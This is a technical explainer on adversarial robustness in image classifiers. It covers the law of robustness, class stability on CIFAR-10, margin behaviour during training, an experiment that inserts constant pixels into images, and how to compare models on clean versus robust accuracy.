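The argument relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a slowly changing function take nearly the same value on almost all inputs. If the function has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the inputs have dimension $d$, the probability that it differs from its average by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$, where $c$ depends on the distribution. A given smooth function is therefore unlikely to fit random errors in the labels, which requires different values on different inputs. The chance that it fits the errors on all $n$ examples is roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent about $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely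 to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the law, $L \gtrsim \sqrt{nd/p}$.

A classifier's final answer jumps from one class to another, so it has no useful Lipschitz constant, and rescaling can give its scores any constant. von Berg and colleagues therefore restate the law in terms of class stability $S$, the expected input margin. They prove that a classifier that fits its training data too well must satisfy, apart from constants,

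$$S \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}.$$

CIFAR-10 has $n = 50{,}000$ training images of $d = 3{,}072$ numbers each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. A network with 50,000 parameters would have a class stability of at most about $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$. High stability would need around 150 million parameters.

This number has to be rescaled for the usual benchmarks, because a stability of 1 here is about as large as the spread of the data. If pixel values vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.25, a typical CIFAR-10 image lies about 14 from the average image in $\ell_2$ distance. An average margin of 0.5, the usual $\ell_2$ budget, is only 3.6% of that. The required number of parameters grows with the square of the stability, so the formula gives $154 \text{ million} \times 0.036^2$, or about 200,000, for this margin. The calculation is rough because the constants are unknown,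 but it suggests that the law doesn't explain why networks with millions of parameters still fail at the usual budgets.

The proof also makes assumptions that may not hold for images:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Data spread evenly over a sphere do, but nobody has established this for photographs.
- Even the best classifier available to the model makes some errors, for example because some labels are wrong, and the trained classifier's training error is clearly below that level.
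- The set of possible classifiers is finite, as it is when a computer stores each parameter with limited precision. A second theorem covers infinite sets, but it limits the average ratio of score margin to Lipschitz constant instead of $S$.

The relevant $d$ may also be much smaller than the number of pixel values if real images vary in only a few independent ways. With an effective dimension of 40, $nd$ for CIFAR-10 would be 2 million.

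Isoperimetry is an important assumption. More and colleagues describe how Wu and colleagues extended the law to arbitrary distributions, where the lower bound on $L$ grows only as $n^{1/d}$. For CIFAR-10, $50{,}000^{1/3072}$ is about 1.004, so this version places almost no constraint on $L$ in practice.

More and colleagues connect the law to robustness on new data. For a squared loss and labels with a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, they prove that the gap between a model's robust loss on new data and on its training data is at least

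$$\sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\rho\big)^2,$$

where $\hat R$ is the clean training loss and $\rho$ the budget. Suppose $\sigma^2 = 0.10$, $\hat R = 0.01$ and $L\rho = 0.1$. The robust training loss is then at most $(0.1 + 0.1)^2 = 0.04$. No model can have an expected loss below 0.10 on new data, so the gap is at least 0.06. A smooth model that has memorized noisy labels can thus look robust on its training data while doing much worse on new data.

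### Testing the law on trained networks

von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, until each classified at least 99% of its training data correctly. They estimated class stability by increasing the size of an attack until the answer changed. Wider networks had higher stability, and for fully connected CIFAR-10 networks stability followed the same trend as test accuracy. Common measures based on the size of the weights did not. Stability also rose with width in MNIST networks built from step functions, whose scores jump in the way that the earlier law excludes.

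These experiments are consistent with the law's direction, but they don't test the threshold of $nd$ parameters, because even the widest fully connected CIFAR-10 network, with eight hidden layers of 2,048 units, has only about 36 million. Those networks also had a test accuracy of only about 50%, so they are weak evidence about competitive models. The law gives a necessary condition, and von Berg and colleagues leave open whether meeting it is also sufficient. Size alone isn't enough with ordinary training, since PGD reduces the accuracy of large undefended networks to almost zero.

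Size seems to help robustly trained networks. With β = 1 and the same attack, Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 had 87.0% clean and 44.7% robust accuracy, while a much wider network had 88.6% and 49.1%. Benchmark results have also improved, from 56.6% accuracy under PGD for the best TRADES network of 2019 to 71.1% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, for the best CIFAR-10 model that Boytsov and colleagues cited from RobustBench in 2024. Larger networks, more data and new training methods may all have contributed, so this improvement doesn't isolate the effect of size.

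### What ordinary training does to the margins

Even among undefended models, higher accuracy can accompany smaller distances. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and related the $\ell_\infty$ distance at which attacks succeeded to the models' accuracy:

$$\text{distance} = \big[4.3\,\ln(1 - \text{accuracy}) + 8.5\big] \times 10^{-2}.$$

This gives a distance of 0.046 at 60% accuracy and 0.016 at 80%. The paper suggests that a model needs to be more sensitive to tell similar classes apart, such as dog breeds, and that this sensitivity also lets smaller changes fool it. The models differ in design as well as accuracy, so the comparison can't show that higher accuracy itself reduced the distance.

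Wu and Yu instead tracked the margins of single models during training. In a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the minimum margin grew while the average margin shrank, and they saw the same pattern in six other models, including convolutional networks. The average margin kept falling after the test error had stopped changing, so part of the robustness lost in ordinary training brings no gain in accuracy. For the nonlinear networks, Wu and Yu estimated margins from slopes at random nearby points, which may miss the steepest slopes, so the trend is more reliable than the values.

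They then trained networks to have a larger average margin in their internal features, while also applying the penalty on each layer's stretching factor. In a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy fell from 54.0% to 50.4%, while accuracy under PGD at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.4 rose from 10.0% to 35.7%.

A convolutional network seemed to gain robustness without losing clean accuracy. Its accuracy under attack rose from 28.9% to 50.0%, while its clean accuracy went from 76.6% to 76.8%. This result is less certain because Wu and Yu tested only with PGD, and accuracy that levels off as the allowed distance grows can be a sign that the attack is failing. Between distances of 0.3 and 0.4, the new network lost only 2.4 points and the ordinary one 1.3, while an adversarially trained network lost 7.4.

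Robust training can also make margins larger than the threat model requires. If an image's margin grows from 9/255 to 20/255, robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't change. But moving the boundary that far may put images of a neighbouring class on the wrong side of it, which lowers clean accuracy. The cap in Wu and Yu's training method limits these excessive margins.

von Berg and colleagues make a related point about class stability. The most accurate possible classifier has a finite stability, so pushing the average margin beyond that level must reduce accuracy. They offer this as the reason why stability stopped rising in their widest networks. Since those networks were wrong on about half the test images, they can only have approached the best classifier of their own kind.

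### Adding constant pixels

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, tried to raise accuracy to see how robustness would change. They enlarged each CIFAR-10 image by inserting rows and columns of fixed-value pixels between the original pixels. A ResNet-18 trained on the enlarged images reached 95.6% clean accuracy, compared with 90.5% for one trained on the original images.

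Under PGD at 8/255, the ordinary network kept 0.07% accuracy and the new one 0.00%, so the robustness that Bai and colleagues report trading for this gain was very small. The attacks were also unequal, because on the new network the attacker could change the inserted pixels as well as the original ones. In the paper's main setting, which enlarges each side of the image fivefold, 24 of every 25 pixels are inserted.

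To find out where the new network was vulnerable, they attacked it and then reset the inserted pixels to their fixed value before classification. Accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 88.1%, and under AutoAttack to 86.3%. They conclude that the network becomes more accurate by creating steep slopes along the inserted pixels, while remaining stable when only the original pixels change.

The reset shows that these attacks relied on the inserted pixels, but not that the network resists changes to the original ones, because the attacks didn't account for the reset. An attacker who knew about it would change only the original pixels, which Bai and colleagues don't test. They say they are analysing geometry, not proposing an undefeatable defence. Accuracy after the reset was also higher against 20-step PGD (88.1%) than against a ten-step attack (60.0%), which is a warning sign.

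Other results in the same paper contradict the proposed explanation. When the images were enlarged by a factor of two, clean accuracy still rose to 95.1%, but resetting the inserted pixels left only 0.01% accuracy under PGD. Changes to the original pixels were enough to fool that network, so its higher accuracy didn't come with stability against those changes. The network's first layer skips every other position, which discards detail from a 32 × 32 image. Enlarging the image preserves more of that detail, which may be a simpler explanation for the accuracy gain. A control that enlarges images by repeating their own pixels would test this.

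### Comparing two models that differ in both figures

If one model has higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy under the same strong attack and budget, it is the better choice at that budget. Otherwise the choice depends on how often attacks occur and how much the errors cost. When a share $q$ of inputs comes from an attacker and all errors cost the same, a model's expected accuracy is

$$(1-q) \times \text{clean accuracy} + q \times \text{robust accuracy}.$$

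In Zhang and colleagues' wider network, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points, from 88.6% to 84.9%, and raised robust accuracy by 7.5 points, from 49.1% to 56.6%. The more robust version is better overall only if more than $3.7/(3.7+7.5)$, or about a third, of all inputs are attacked. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 5%.

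Yang and colleagues observe that most inputs to a practical system are natural, and that a designer might abandon robustness altogether if it requires giving up accuracy on those inputs. A self-driving car, for example, mostly encounters ordinary road signs. Designers can use the formula to check whether abandoning robustness is reasonable for a particular system.

Raising β from 1 to 6 adds 7.5 points of robust accuracy, but this doesn't justify the loss of clean accuracy when an attacker can try many inputs and needs only one to work. With ten randomly chosen images, such an attacker would succeed at least once about 99.9% of the time against the model with β = 1 and 99.7% of the time against the model with β = 6, so neither model protects against this attacker.

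Comparing training methods requires more than one model from each. The ResNet-18 models with β = 1 and β = 5 differ by 5.3 points of clean accuracy and 6.0 points of robust accuracy, although both were trained with TRADES. Researchers who propose a new method should therefore vary the settings of both the new method and the old one, then compare robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy. For example, at 83.8% clean accuracy, a new method would have to exceed 49.7% robust accuracy to improve on TRADES with this network and attack. Both methods should also use the same training data and network size, since changing either can raise both clean and robust accuracy.

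The attack must also be strong enough to rank the models correctly. Under an older attack called C&W, Zhang and colleagues' model with β = 1 had 84.0% accuracy and the one with β = 6 had 81.2%, the opposite of their order under PGD. The older attack caused so few errors that its results mostly reflect clean accuracy. Small differences may also be due to chance. On 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point, so a lead of less than one point is weak evidence that one model is more robust.
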